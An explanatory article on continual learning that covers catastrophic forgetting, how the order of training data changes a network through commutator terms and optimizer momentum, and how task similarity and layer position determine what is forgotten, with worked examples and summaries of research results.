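# How the order of training data shapes a neural network, and why continual learning without task labels is hard

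## Tasks, streams and forgetting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Two networks that start from the same weights and train on the same examples in different orders can end up with different skills and gaps.

Continual learning is machine learning on data whose order nobody can randomise. The data arrive as a stream, a sequence of examples in the order the learner receives them. Their distribution changes along the way, and the learner has little or no access to earlier examples. Deep networks perform poorly under these conditions. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies that receive new data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data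 together, despite the computing cost, because training on the new data alone does not work.

### Gradient steps and shuffled data

An image enters a network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to produce a new list for the next layer. The final list is the answer, for instance a score for each of the ten digits. The numbers in between are called activations, and the activations an input produces are the network's representation of that input. A middle layer with 100 units represents each image as 100 numbers.

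The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. Training lowers it by gradient steps. The gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, so a small move in the opposite direction brings the loss down:

w_new = w_old − η · ∇ℓᵢ(w_old)

Here w is the full list of weights, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. (In practice each step averages the gradient over a small batch of examples.) Only example i appears in the formula. What the network learned from earlier examples is stored in w_old, and the step changes those weights without checking how this affects the network's answers on those examples.

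Training on new examples sometimes improves the network's answers on old ones too, depending on whether both sets of examples pull the weights in the same direction. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) tests for this by multiplying the gradient on the new example by the gradient on stored old examples, entry by entry, and adding up the products. If the total is negative, a small gradient step on the new example raises the loss on the old ones.

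Ordinary training keeps these conflicts in balance by shuffling the dataset into a new random order before each full pass, or epoch. *On Convergence of Incremental Gradient for Non-Convex Smooth Functions* (2023) describes this method, called random reshuffling, as standard practice in deep learning. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and the network trains on batches of ten. When the photographs are shuffled, nearly every batch contains both animals, so a step that improves the network on cats at the expense of dogs is corrected almost at once. When they are sorted by animal, the network takes 500 steps on cats and then 500 on dogs, and the dog batches contain no cat photographs to correct steps that make the network worse on cats.

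Some theory also favours reshuffling. Textbook stochastic gradient descent draws an example at random at every step, so it may use one example twice before it has used another at all. Liu (2026), in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the error bound for reshuffling is never of a worse order than the bound for random draws, at any reasonable step size, and is strictly better once the number of epochs is large enough. The proof covers smooth convex problems, where the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss surface is generally not convex, so the theorem supports reshuffling but does not fully explain its success.

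Shuffling requires access to the entire dataset and the freedom to reorder it. It also fits the assumption behind most supervised learning, that every example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. A stream whose distribution changes over time breaks that assumption.

### What happens without shuffling

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and French (1999) gives the figures in a review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. Within one to five trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none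 of the original sums right. In the first trials it even did worse on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

A task is a stretch of the stream, or a set of stretches, that counts as one learning problem. The ones are one task and the twos are another, and the point where the ones stop and the twos begin is a task boundary. Training on one task at a time, as in this example, is called blocked training, while interleaved training mixes examples from all tasks.

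McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment copied a study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood, in which people learned pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective (*dax* with *regal*, for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. People forgot the first list gradually, but the network forgot it almost at once. After an amount of practice on the second list that left people remembering about half of the first, the network remembered almost none of it. When it trained on both lists together, it learned all the pairs. McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, gave the first list extra training and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes helped enough. They called the effect catastrophic interference. It is now more often called catastrophic forgetting, which means a sharp loss of performance on earlier data caused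 by training on later data.

*Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reached the same conclusion with a different test, in which networks studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. They also had trouble telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, and more learning often made this worse.

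Researchers expected some interference, but its size surprised them. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, but they do not. French pictures every possible setting of the weights as a point in a space. Learning the first set of patterns brings the network to a point that suits them. Learning the next set moves it to a point that suits the new patterns, and nothing in the procedure requires that point to suit the old ones as well.

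The network is large enough to hold both tasks, because it learns both when their examples are interleaved. Some setting of the weights therefore serves both tasks, but blocked training fails to reach it.

French traces forgetting to the network's use of the same weights for every input. Sharing weights lets what the network learns about one input carry over to similar inputs, but it also means that a change made for one input disturbs the others. Several early remedies made representations overlap less, for example by letting only a few units be active for each input. They reduced forgetting but made the networks worse at handling new examples.

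Animals may show some of the same forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if nothing remained of the first lesson. Rats that had first learned both intervals mixed together could later switch between them quickly. Erasure is only one possible explanation, but the contrast between blocked and mixed training looks much like the one in networks.

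Researchers observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks in 1989 and confirmed it in modern deep networks in 2013. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that it still often occurs when large language models are trained on one new task after another.

### Measuring what a network keeps

Suppose a network scores 95% on test examples from task 1 after training on it. It then trains on task 2, after which it scores 90% on task 2 and 60% on task 1. Its average accuracy is the mean over the tasks so far, (60 + 90) / 2 = 75%. Its forgetting of task 1 is its highest earlier accuracy on that task minus its current accuracy, 95 − 60 = 35 percentage points.

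This definition of forgetting comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018). With more than two tasks, forgetting is averaged over every task except the latest. The word "best" matters when accuracy rises before it falls. In their example, a network's accuracy on task 1 is 70% after task 1, 80% after task 2, 60% after task 3 and 50% after task 4, so forgetting on task 1 is 80 − 50 = 30 points. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had used a slightly different measure, backward transfer, which is accuracy now minus accuracy just after the task's own training. It is −20 points in this example because it doesn't count the gain from task 2. In the two-task case, backward transfer is −35 points, which matches forgetting except for the sign.

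An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows why the average is not enough. They made 20 tasks out of handwritten digits, each with 1,000 images turned by a fixed angle between 0 and 180 degrees. They trained the same kind of network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, either on all the images shuffled together or on one angle after another.

| Passes through each task's data | Average accuracy, shuffled | Average accuracy, one task after another | Backward transfer, one task after another |
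|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 53% | −8 points |
| 2 | 87% | 49% | −25 points |
| 5 | 89% | 43% | −40 points |

The gap between the two accuracy columns is an order effect, a difference in the trained network that comes only from the order of the same data. It widens from 30 points after one pass to 46 after five. Adding the lost accuracy back gives the network's accuracy on each task just after training on it, which was about 61% with one pass and about 81% with five. With one pass, most of the shortfall against shuffled training came from tasks that the network had never learned well. With five, it learned the tasks nearly as well as the shuffled network did, then lost half of what it had learned.

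A drop in accuracy can also overstate how much a network has forgotten. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, took networks that seemed to have lost everything and trained them again on the old material. Many relearned it much faster than they had first learned it, so something had survived in the weights. Later work found cases where less survived, and a 35-point fall in accuracy could occur in either case.

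Average accuracy alone also doesn't show whether a network is forgetting old tasks or failing to learn new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues compare a network that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, because it keeps nothing, with one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, because it cannot learn anything new. Both average 50%. Most methods fall somewhere between these extremes. The tension between keeping old knowledge (stability) and remaining able to learn new data (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity trade-off.

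This trade-off appears in methods that add a penalty to the loss when training moves weights that mattered for earlier tasks. As Chaudhry and colleagues explain, a heavy penalty reduces forgetting but leaves the network unable to fit the new task, while a light one lets it learn the new task but forget the old ones. They call the failure to learn intransigence, and measure it as a reference network's accuracy on the new task, after training on all the data so far, minus the sequential learner's accuracy on that task. If a reference network scored 93% on task 2 in the example above, the sequential learner's 90% would mean an intransigence of 3 points.

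Keeping all the old data and mixing it into every later batch would remove most of the difficulty. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning*, list storage, computing time and privacy as objections. Replay is a less demanding compromise that mixes a limited number of stored or generated old examples into current training.

Storing past examples can greatly reduce forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept 5,120 of the 20,000 rotated digits in memory and, before each step, applied the gradient test described above to every earlier task. If a step would have raised the loss on any of them, they replaced it with the nearest step that would not. Average accuracy after five passes was 89%, the same as with shuffled data. But the method stores examples by task and computes a separate gradient for each task, so it needs a task label for every example.

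### Who marks the tasks, and who sets the order

A task label tells the learner which task an example belongs to. Each item in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's stream consists of an input, the correct answer and a task label. The label can be just a number or something more detailed, such as a paragraph describing the task. Sometimes the learner can't do without it. For example, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so the learner can't be sure which answer is correct without knowing the angle.

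Researchers usually build benchmarks with known task labels and boundaries. A common one divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and presents them in turn. Real data is seldom divided so cleanly. A car's camera that has only seen dry roads may encounter rain that starts gradually, stops and later returns, with no signal marking the changes. Van de Ven and colleagues describe such streams by a schedule, which gives the probability of meeting each task at each moment. These probabilities may change smoothly, and old tasks may return. Continual learning is task-free when the learner receives neither task labels nor task boundaries. There are also intermediate cases, such as a learner that has labels during training but not afterwards.

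The order of a stream can come from different sources. In the road example, it comes from the world. A designer can also choose it, as McCloskey and Cohen did when they put the ones before the twos. An order designed to make learning easier is called a curriculum. A learner that acts partly determines its own order. A robot that has learned to open doors will see rooms that a robot without that skill never sees, so its current abilities affect which examples it gets next.

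How does the order of training data affect a network, and how much of that effect can we predict? What does a learner lack without task labels?

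## Why training on A then B differs from B then A

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on a batch from task A and then one on a batch from task B. A copy with the same starting weights and learning rate trains on the same two batches in the opposite order. The two networks end with slightly different weights because a gradient depends on the current weights. In either order, the first step moves the weights, so the second gradient is computed at different weights than if its batch had come first.

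### One step on each task

Let w₀ be the shared starting weights, g_A and g_B the gradients of the two tasks' losses at w₀, and η the learning rate. The Hessians H_A and H_B are tables of the losses' second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one entry of the gradient changes as one weight moves, so a Hessian describes how sharply the loss surface curves. Multiplying H_B by g_A gives the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights move along A's gradient.

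A step on A takes the weights to w₀ − ηg_A. At that point B's gradient is no longer g_B but roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A. The step on B subtracts η times this new gradient, so the network ends at

w_AB = w₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + terms of order η³

Swapping the letters gives the other order:

w_BA = w₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B + terms of order η³

The first-order part, −η(g_A + g_B), is the same in both lines, because each order subtracts ηg_A once and ηg_B once, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. It cancels when one line is subtracted from the other:

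w_AB − w_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + terms of order η³

When the learning rate η is small, the η³ terms are much smaller than the rest. Halving η then halves each step but cuts the order effect to about a quarter.

Mathematicians call the expression H_B g_A − H_A g_B a commutator, or Lie bracket. It measures how much the result of two operations depends on their order. It is zero if A and B have the same loss or depend on entirely separate weights. So this kind of order effect requires two different tasks that share weights, and French also blamed shared weights for forgetting.

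Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived the term for two successive batches from a changing stream. Dherin expects the bracket to be close to zero for batches from the same task, because their losses are similar, and large where the data change sharply, as at a task boundary. Dherin conjectures that this is linked to catastrophic forgetting but does not test the idea.

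### An example with one weight

Take a network with a single weight w. Task A has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Task B has the loss 2(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1 and curves four times as sharply. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

- **A then B.** A's gradient at 0 is −1, so the first step moves w to 0.1. B's gradient there is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4, so the second step moves w to 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34.
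- **B then A.** B's gradient at 0 is 4, so the first step moves w to −0.4. A's gradient there is −1.4, so the second step moves w to −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26.

The gap is −0.34 − (−0.26) = −0.08. The Hessians are 1 for A and 4 for B, so the formula gives 0.01 × (4 × (−1) − 1 × 4) = −0.08. The formula is exact here because a quadratic loss has constant curvature, which leaves no η³ terms.

If order made no difference, both runs would have ended at −0.3. Instead, each ended a little closer to the optimum of its last task, because the first step had made the second gradient larger. The step on A moved the weight away from B's optimum, which raised B's gradient from 4 to 4.4. Similarly, the step on B moved the weight away from A's optimum, which changed A's gradient from −1 to −1.4. For two quadratic losses in one weight, the last task always has this advantage, wherever the weight starts.

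With many weights, changing the order does not always lower one loss and raise the other. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) plots a pair of losses for which changing the order lowers both in some regions.

### Training each task to its optimum

The bracket describes short training. The table below continues the one-weight example with more steps on each task before the switch. The last column extends the small-step formula to k steps per task by multiplying −0.08 by k², because swapping two blocks of k steps changes the order of k² pairs of steps.

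| Steps on each task | A then B ends at | B then A ends at | Gap | Small-step formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.340 | −0.260 | −0.080 | −0.08 |
| 5 | −0.890 | −0.135 | −0.755 | −2.00 |
| 20 | −1.000 | 0.757 | −1.757 | −32.00 |
| To the optimum | −1 | 1 | −2 | does not apply |

After k steps on each task the gap is −2(1 − 0.9ᵏ)(1 − 0.6ᵏ), a stepwise version of a formula that Rukhovich and colleagues give for continuous training on quadratic losses. The size of the gap can never exceed 2, the distance between the two optima. By five steps the small-step formula still has the right sign but is already far off in size. Training to the optimum of the last task leaves the weight at that optimum, with no trace of the first task.

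A network with more weights can keep part of the first task. Suppose there are two weights, A's loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² and B's is ½(w₁ + w₂)². The setting (1, −1) brings both losses to zero. Starting from (0, 0), training on A moves the weights to (1, 0), and training on B then moves them to (0.5, −0.5), where the loss on A is 0.125. In the other order, B's loss is already zero at the start, so only training on A changes the weights. It moves them to (1, 0), where the loss on B is 0.5. Both orders solve their last task perfectly and neither reaches (1, −1), but training on B first leaves four times as much loss on the first task. In longer sequences, the similarity of the tasks also affects how much of the earlier tasks the network retains.

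### Predicting the better order

The bracket can also show which order is better for a third dataset, E. Multiplying the change in the weights by E's gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the approximate difference in E's loss:

loss on E after A then B − loss on E after B then A ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

If the result is negative, A should come first. E can also be an old task that the network should not forget. In the one-weight example, suppose E is task A. Its gradient at the start is −1, so the estimate is −1 × −0.08 = 0.08, which means the loss on A should be 0.08 higher if A comes first. The true difference is 0.104. The estimate is too low because A's gradient changes as the weight moves. At −0.3, the weight both orders would reach without an order effect, the gradient is −1.3, and −1.3 × −0.08 = 0.104.

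Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, applied this method, including the shifted reference point, to language models. Each trial used two training datasets and a third for evaluation. Sweeney computed the score once from the starting weights, then trained the model in both orders to see which gave the lower loss on the third dataset. A prediction was correct if it matched the better order, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

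There were three main settings. The first was instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers. Each dataset was a category of tasks, such as summarisation. The second was preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Both used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The third continued the training of Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, on text from different sources.

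| Steps on each dataset | Instruction tuning (480 trials) | Preference tuning (356 trials) | Text sources (1,020 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | | | 94.3% |
| 10 | | | 89.4% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | | | 65.3% |

The one-step accuracy mostly confirms the derivation, which applies to exactly that case. The results at 20 and 50 steps are more informative, because by then the weights have moved well away from the point where Sweeney computed the score. As in the one-weight example, the order effect often keeps the same sign after the formula no longer gives its size correctly.

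A simpler rule is to train last on the dataset whose gradient points most nearly in the same direction as the target's. Across four language models trained on text sources, this rule was right 61% to 78% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for the bracket. On an image-generating model, the rule was right 89% of the time and the bracket 91%. The bracket takes more computation because it needs two products of a Hessian and a gradient, but at about five or more steps per dataset it was faster than trying both orders. Sweeney also combined pairwise scores to order longer lists of datasets, which is a form of curriculum design.

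The experiments were narrow. Those on language models trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1% to 2% of the weights. When Sweeney trained the same kinds of matrices in eight layers of Llama, accuracy was 80.9%. Both orders used the same batches, which removes a source of noise that would make the better order harder to predict in practice. Each model's learning rate was also chosen in a pilot run, and it affected accuracy. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on text sources was 56% at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 84% at 0.003.

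The most serious limit is that the derivation assumes plain gradient steps. Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that computes weight changes from running averages of past gradients and of their squares. With AdamW, the predictions were right 48%, 51%, 57% and 47% of the time after 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, which is close to guessing.

### Optimizers with memory

The first-order parts cancel only if every gradient has the same weight wherever it falls in the sequence. This isn't true for an optimizer that averages over past gradients. Sweeney (2026) proved in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* that such an optimizer generally produces an order effect proportional to the learning rate η, whereas plain gradient steps produce one proportional to η².

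Suppose each step in the one-weight example now uses a form of momentum, following a running average that starts at zero and combines 90% of the previous average with 10% of the new gradient. A then B ends at about −0.021 and B then A at about −0.066. The gap is +0.044, so its sign has reversed and the first task has the advantage. This happens because the first gradient contributes to both steps, with a total weight of 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, while the second contributes to only one, with a weight of 0.10.

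With this kind of momentum, part of the difference arises because most of the second gradient is still in the running average when training ends. Later steps would apply it if training continued, so the effect matters most for data that arrive shortly before training stops. Sweeney calculates that by the end of a window of 16 AdamW steps, the first gradient has a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100.

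Measurements agree with the theory. When Sweeney varied the learning rate η on Pythia-1B, another small language model, the order effect grew roughly in proportion to η with momentum (exponent 0.998) and to η² without it (exponent 1.988). *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers. Across two datasets and five network designs, order sensitivity came from the optimizer's stored averages, and resetting those averages neutralised it.

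This helps explain why the bracket fails under AdamW, since a larger effect, possibly of the opposite sign, can hide it. The bracket may still be useful over longer training. Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on equal amounts of English and Russian using Adam, a close relative of AdamW. From four points in training, they ran 4,000 steps with more of one language, then 4,000 with more of the other, and compared the result with an even mix. The model generally did better on the language with the larger share at the end. The bracket gave the right direction at three of the four points, but four points are too few to settle the matter.

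### Is order a signal of its own?

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, makes the much stronger claim that the order of examples is an information channel separate from their content. LeDoux trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. The training set held 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of those possible. Four runs used the same pairs and starting weights but arranged the pairs differently.

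| Arrangement of the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer, repeated every epoch | 0.01%, the level of guessing |

Networks can solve this kind of problem by representing numbers as repeating waves. In the first run, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. It appeared with all six random seeds LeDoux tried. No single example contains the number 99, so the network must have picked it up from the arrangement of the examples.

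However, as LeDoux acknowledges, repeating one order of the data fixes which 256 examples share a batch as well as the order of the batches. In the sorted run, about 3,000 examples have each remainder, so most batches contain only one remainder, and the number 99 affects both what each batch contains and the order of the batches. The experiment shows that the arrangement of identical data can determine whether a network learns a task, but it does not show that the commutator between successive batches is the cause. Testing that would require keeping the batches the same and changing only their order.

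LeDoux also measured how much of the gradient comes from the order of the data, by comparing the average gradient over an epoch with the average from three reshuffled epochs and counting whatever pointed in a different direction as the ordering part. This part made up 83% to 89% of the total in all four runs, including the reshuffled one, so its size does not distinguish the runs that learned from those that failed. Sweeney adds that ordering can account for a large share of the gradient without changing the final weights much.

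A second measurement has a problem in its definition. LeDoux estimates the ordering term from the Hessian, then defines the content term as the observed gradient plus that estimate. The estimate was much larger than the observed gradient, so the two terms were bound to come out almost identical.

The result may also be specific to this kind of arithmetic. LeDoux notes that almost any fixed order of these numbers contains repeating patterns that suit the solution, which may not be true of text or images. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, every arrangement except sorting by answer succeeded. The fixed random order needed 9% to 32% fewer epochs than reshuffling. The detailed measurements come from a single seed.

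*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026) makes a smaller claim and supports it better. For one plain gradient step on each of two datasets, it converts the bracket into a score for each token (a word or word fragment) in a language model's vocabulary, and the scores add up to the predicted difference in loss between the two orders. A small part of the vocabulary accounts for most of the effect. With a code dataset and a legal one, for example, nine of the twenty highest-scoring tokens were digits. Reducing the training weight of the ten tokens that contributed most to the gap closed a median of 32% of it in Qwen-3-4B, while doing the same to equally common tokens with scores near zero had almost no effect.

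The paper also used the bracket to identify which of two trained models had seen A first. This worked in 66 of 72 cases across four language models. The test requires both models, both datasets and the original starting weights. With only one of the two trained models, the method did no better than chance on three of the four language models. The trace also fades quickly. In the runs that showed it at the start, a median of 7% remained after 16 further steps on other data.

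### What shuffling hides

In blocked training, every step on A comes before every step on B, so the small order effects add up in the same direction. Shuffling puts A before B about as often as B before A, so the effects partly cancel.

In the one-weight example, if training repeatedly takes one step on A and then one on B, the weight settles at −0.74, measured after each pair of steps. With B first in every pair, it settles at −0.57. If a coin toss decides the order of each pair, the weight averages −0.65 but keeps moving, typically by about 0.05 either side of that average. Shuffling replaces the consistent push towards one task with random variation, so a run's final weight depends on its last few coin tosses.

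Sweeney's work on optimizer memory shows that, under its theory's assumptions, order effects grow roughly with √N over N stretches of training if each stretch is shuffled independently, but can grow with N if every stretch uses the same order. After 100 stretches, the effect is about 10 times that of one stretch with independent shuffles, and up to 100 times with a repeated order.

The remaining variation can be large enough to mislead an experiment. Sweeney trained Llama-3.2-1B with AdamW on 50/50 and 70/30 mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 different shuffles of each. The average difference in loss between the mixtures was tiny. Comparing one shuffle of each mixture gave the wrong sign 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% of the time, close to chance, at the highest. Reusing one shuffle makes such a comparison repeatable but no more reliable. By Sweeney's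 formula, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 8 shuffles of each mixture at the lowest learning rate and about 175 at the highest.

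## How task similarity and position decide what is forgotten

In the last section's two-weight example, the setting (1, −1) solved both tasks, but training did not reach it in either order. To see how task similarity affects the outcome, we write each task as a single example with an input of length 1 and use plain squared error as the loss. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and task B has input (1, 1)/√2 and target 0.

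The settings that solve A form a vertical line in the plane of possible weights, and those that solve B form a diagonal line through the origin. The lines cross at (1, −1).

### Training as projection

A gradient step on a linear model moves the weights only along the direction of the current input. Full training on a task therefore moves them to the nearest point that solves it, called the projection onto the task's solution set. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) bases its analysis on these projections. In the example, training on A and then B projects the weights onto A's line and then onto B's, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 on A. The reverse order leaves a squared error of 0.5 on B.

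In general, if w* is the joint solution, training on task t gives

w_t − w* = P_t (w_{t−1} − w*)

where P_t is the projection that removes the part of the gap lying along task t's inputs. A sequence of tasks multiplies these projections together, and the product depends on their order. The gap to the joint solution never grows, but whatever remains of it may lie along an old task's inputs, and that part is the forgetting.

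Evron and colleagues proved that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their targets, exactly when every angle between their input directions is 0° or 90°. At 0° the tasks require the same thing, and at 90° training on one does not change the answers to the other. For an angle θ in between, the largest possible error on the earlier task after one pass is sin²θ · cos²θ times the squared length of w*. This is greatest at 45°, the angle in the example, where training on B first produces the maximum error, ¼ × 2 = 0.5.

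Alternating between the two tasks changes which angle causes the most forgetting. The table gives the largest possible error on the earlier task, as a fraction of the squared length of w*.

| Angle between the tasks' inputs | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 15° | 0.063 | 0.018 |
| 45° | 0.250 | under 0.001 |
| 75° | 0.063 | under 0.001 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

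Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it lasts because each projection makes little progress towards the joint solution. When the tasks are 45° apart, each extra round cuts the error to a quarter.

Forgetting can be far worse in longer sequences. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which the model sees each task once and ends up forgetting almost everything. Each task differs only slightly from the one before, so the weights barely approach the joint solution, and the last task's solution set lies almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or at random, forgetting shrinks towards zero. The upper bound on forgetting grows with the square of the number of tasks for cycles, but does not depend on that number for random order.

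### Similar inputs with different rules

Angles between inputs are enough here because one set of weights solves every task. Real tasks may share inputs and still demand different answers. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, separate these two kinds of similarity. For a very wide network with one output layer for all tasks, and a strong penalty on changing the weights, a simplified version of their theory gives

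forgetting of task 1 after task 2 = 2(γ_RF − γ_rule)

Forgetting is the error on task 1's training data, scaled so that a network answering zero to everything scores 1. γ_RF measures how much the two tasks share the features that matter for their answers, and γ_rule measures how much the two rules agree on those shared features. Forgetting is small if both numbers are low, because the tasks rely on different features, or if both are high, because the tasks use the same features in the same way. It is large when the tasks rely on the same features but map them to different answers. With γ_RF at 0.8 and γ_rule at 0, the formula gives a forgetting of 1.6, which is worse than answering zero every time.

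Shan and colleagues tested this on tasks built from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. They varied how many images two tasks shared, how many of the shared images mattered for the answer, and how many changed label. The formula closely matched the forgetting, but input overlap alone did not predict it.

Little forgetting after one task switch does not always mean little forgetting after many. In sequences with little forgetting at first, forgetting grew more slowly across dissimilar tasks than across similar ones, where it levelled off, but it ended higher. Deeper networks forgot less after one switch, but their forgetting kept growing over more tasks, so depth made much less difference to the final level.

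The time of measurement also matters in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021), where a small "student" network learns to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The researchers set the tasks' similarity exactly, as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. The student had two hidden units and each teacher had one, so the student had room for both teachers. Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can devote separate units to unrelated teachers but has trouble separating teachers that partly overlap.

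They then used wider networks to vary how similar the tasks were in their features and in their readouts, the weights that turn features into answers. Peak forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when both were identical, because the student recovered what it had temporarily forgotten. In the small networks, a student learned the new task faster at first if the tasks were similar, but later got stuck at a higher error than a student whose tasks were nearly unrelated.

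### Which layers forget

These results come from simplified models, but Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They used three common convolutional network designs. In one set of experiments, they split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes, each with its own output layer. In another, both tasks used the same broad categories and output layer, but the kinds of image within each category changed, for example from dolphins to whales.

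They found that the forgetting came mostly from changes in the layers near the output. First, they compared each layer's activations on the same images before and after training on task 2, using centred kernel alignment, which scores the similarity of two representations from 0 to 1. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot. Next, they froze the layers nearest the input during task 2. This had little effect on accuracy on task 2, so learning it did not require those layers to change. Finally, on the split CIFAR-10 tasks, they trained on task 2 normally and then reset some layers to their weights from the end of task 1. Resetting the layers nearest the output, apart from the output layer itself, restored much more accuracy on task 1 than resetting those nearest the input.

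The reset test is the strongest evidence because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect. Two common remedies, replay and elastic weight consolidation (which penalises changes to the weights that mattered for task 1), also work mainly on the later layers. The stronger the remedy, the less the later representations moved. However, Ramasesh and colleagues give an example in which the later layers change greatly without forgetting, because the changes do not overlap with what task 1 uses.

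Their first experiments on similarity gave results that seemed to contradict each other. A network that had learned to tell two animals apart forgot less when the next task was also about animals than when it was about objects such as ships and trucks. But when the network first learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then a second task on two objects, it forgot the object classes more than the animal ones.

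The contradiction disappears if similarity depends on the network's representations and not only on the pictures. Training a network on two animals doesn't teach it to represent animals and objects differently, so a later task about objects is only slightly less similar to the first task than another about animals would be, and it causes slightly more forgetting. A network trained on all four classes has learned to separate animals from objects, so its animal features are different enough from those used in the new object task to avoid most of the forgetting.

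Ramasesh and colleagues formalised this by freezing every layer except the last after task 1. One gradient step on task 2 then changes the network's answer to an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over task 2's images x′. The overlap Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' features, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is the rate at which the loss changes with the answer to x′. If the overlaps are zero, the old answers stay the same. If the tasks are identical, the overlaps are large, but training continues on the same problem. Forgetting requires both overlapping features and conflicting targets.

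They tested this idea in two ways. First, they added a third category, "other", to task 1 and filled it with assorted images. This pushed the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and forgetting fell. Second, they blended each image and label from a dissimilar second task with an image and label from task 1, in varying proportions, and found that forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. Blended photographs are artificial, but they let the researchers vary similarity smoothly while keeping the rest of the experiment the same.

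### When forgetting is zero but learning fails

Giving each task its own output layer, as in the split CIFAR-10 experiment, protects the old readout, but Shan and colleagues found that the later task can then suffer. They analysed two tasks and one hidden layer, again with an extremely strong penalty on changing the hidden weights. The outcome depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units, and on an overall similarity score, γ_sim, from −1 to 1.

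- **Load below 1.** The new output layer can fit task 2 by itself, so the hidden weights stay fixed and nothing is forgotten. Learning of task 2 is good at low loads but deteriorates sharply as the load approaches 1.
- **Load between 1 and 1/γ_sim².** The hidden weights have to change, but they change only in ways that the old output layer ignores. The network still answers task 1 perfectly and fits task 2's training examples, but it fails completely on new examples of task 2.
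- **Load above 1/γ_sim².** The hidden layer learns the rule of task 2. The network now works on new examples but forgets part of task 1.

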